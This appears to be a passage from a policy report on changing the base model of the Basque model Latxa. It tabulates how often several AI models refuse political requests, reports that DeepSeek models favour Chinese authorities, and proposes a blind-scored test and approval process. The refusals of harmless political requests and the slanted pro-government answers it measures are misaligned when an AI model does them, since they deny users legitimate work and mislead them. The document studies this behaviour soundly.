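| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23 | 24 |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, Meta's model hardly differs from the two made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The two Google models differ far more from each other. So a public body can't infer a model's political refusals from the vendor's nationality, and it should test a new version even if it comes from the same vendor.

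The Chinese models stood out on the Board's opinion questions, which asked whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's clear answers about China favoured the authorities. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the authorities in 84% of its clear answers about China but in only 2% of those about Turkey. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting the authorities in any of the five restrictive places, though it sometimes advised against protesting. Counting only refusals would not have revealed this difference.

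The Board couldn't determine the causes. It suspects that the weaker patterns come from the training text and the more consistent ones from later training, when developers teach a model how to respond. If so, Latxa is likely to inherit the more consistent patterns, because HiTZ builds it from instruct models. Training on Basque newspapers might change some of the weaker patterns.

### What nobody has shown in Basque

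Neither the Board's tests nor the ETH Zurich comparison shows how Latxa's answers to political requests in Basque changed when HiTZ moved from Llama to Qwen. The Board tested neither Qwen nor Llama 3.1, and it asked all its questions in English. DeepSeek's results do not reliably predict Qwen's, although Chinese rules on political content apply to the developers of both. The ETH Zurich researchers compared a Qwen and a Llama model in Basque, but mostly on matters such as crime and hacking, and neither model was a version of Latxa.

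Guessing from the English results would be risky, because the political tendencies a model gets from its vendor might be weaker in Basque, as the new Apertus's refusals seem to be, or just as strong.

The subjects that matter most to Basque speakers are also missing from the Board's list. Spain has long had a law against insulting the Crown. A model that has learned to avoid criticising the king of Thailand might also refuse to write a flyer against a visit by the king of Spain. A model trained to reject independence for Taiwan might reject Basque independence too. Both are guesses, but anyone with the two Latxa versions could check them in an afternoon.

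### How to change the starting model safely

EJIE and HiTZ could reuse much of the Board's method, since the Board published its prompts and its rules for recognising a refusal. Under those rules, a flyer that praises its target or stays neutral counts as a refusal, because it isn't what the user asked for. They could replace the limerick with a satirical *bertso*, the sung verse that Basque poets improvise in public.

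A suitable test set might have 600 requests. About 400 would be harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. Another 100 would be political, requesting a flyer and a bertso for each of 25 leaders and institutions, from the Basque Government to the Chinese government, in both Basque and Spanish. Some of these could ask for opinions instead. The last 100 would be texts to translate, including threats and insults.

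The change could then go like this:

1. Before looking at any results, EJIE sets limits, for instance that neither the violation rate nor the false refusal rate may rise by more than five percentage points.
2. HiTZ runs the test set on the old and new versions, with the system prompt and filters that the public service uses, and again on the models alone.
3. Basque speakers score the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
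4. EJIE publishes both sets of results and every answer that changed from a reply to a refusal or the other way round, except where a harmful answer would be dangerous to print.
5. A named official at EJIE approves or rejects the change, and a panel of speakers can block it over the contested subjects.

HiTZ shouldn't approve the change itself, because it chose the new starting model and has an interest in seeing people use it.

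The list of changed answers is important because an overall rate can hide them. In an invented example with 200 harmless requests, the new version refuses 12 that the old one answered and answers 3 that the old one refused. The false refusal rate rises by only 4.5 percentage points, but 15 answers have changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the new version probably refuses more harmless requests. If all 12 new refusals are about Basque politics, the panel should see them.

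Some answers will change by chance. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote three of the five flyers that the Board requested against Japan's prime minister and refused the other two. HiTZ should therefore run the old version twice and count how many answers differ between the runs. The new model is a likely cause of changes only if far more answers than that differ between the old and new versions.

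At two minutes an answer, each reader would need 40 hours to score one full run of both versions. Scoring for the next change would take about half as long, because the readers would already have scored the version in use. EJIE should also repeat the test after a large round of further training, even if the starting model stays the same, because such training can weaken a model's refusals. For a new system prompt, a sample of 100 requests would probably be enough.

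If the current version has a serious security flaw, EJIE may have to replace it at once and run the test afterwards. Otherwise, EJIE could keep the old version running for three months after a change. That would give the makers of BAAI.EUS time to test their own product, and EJIE could switch back if users found a problem that had not appeared in the 600 requests.
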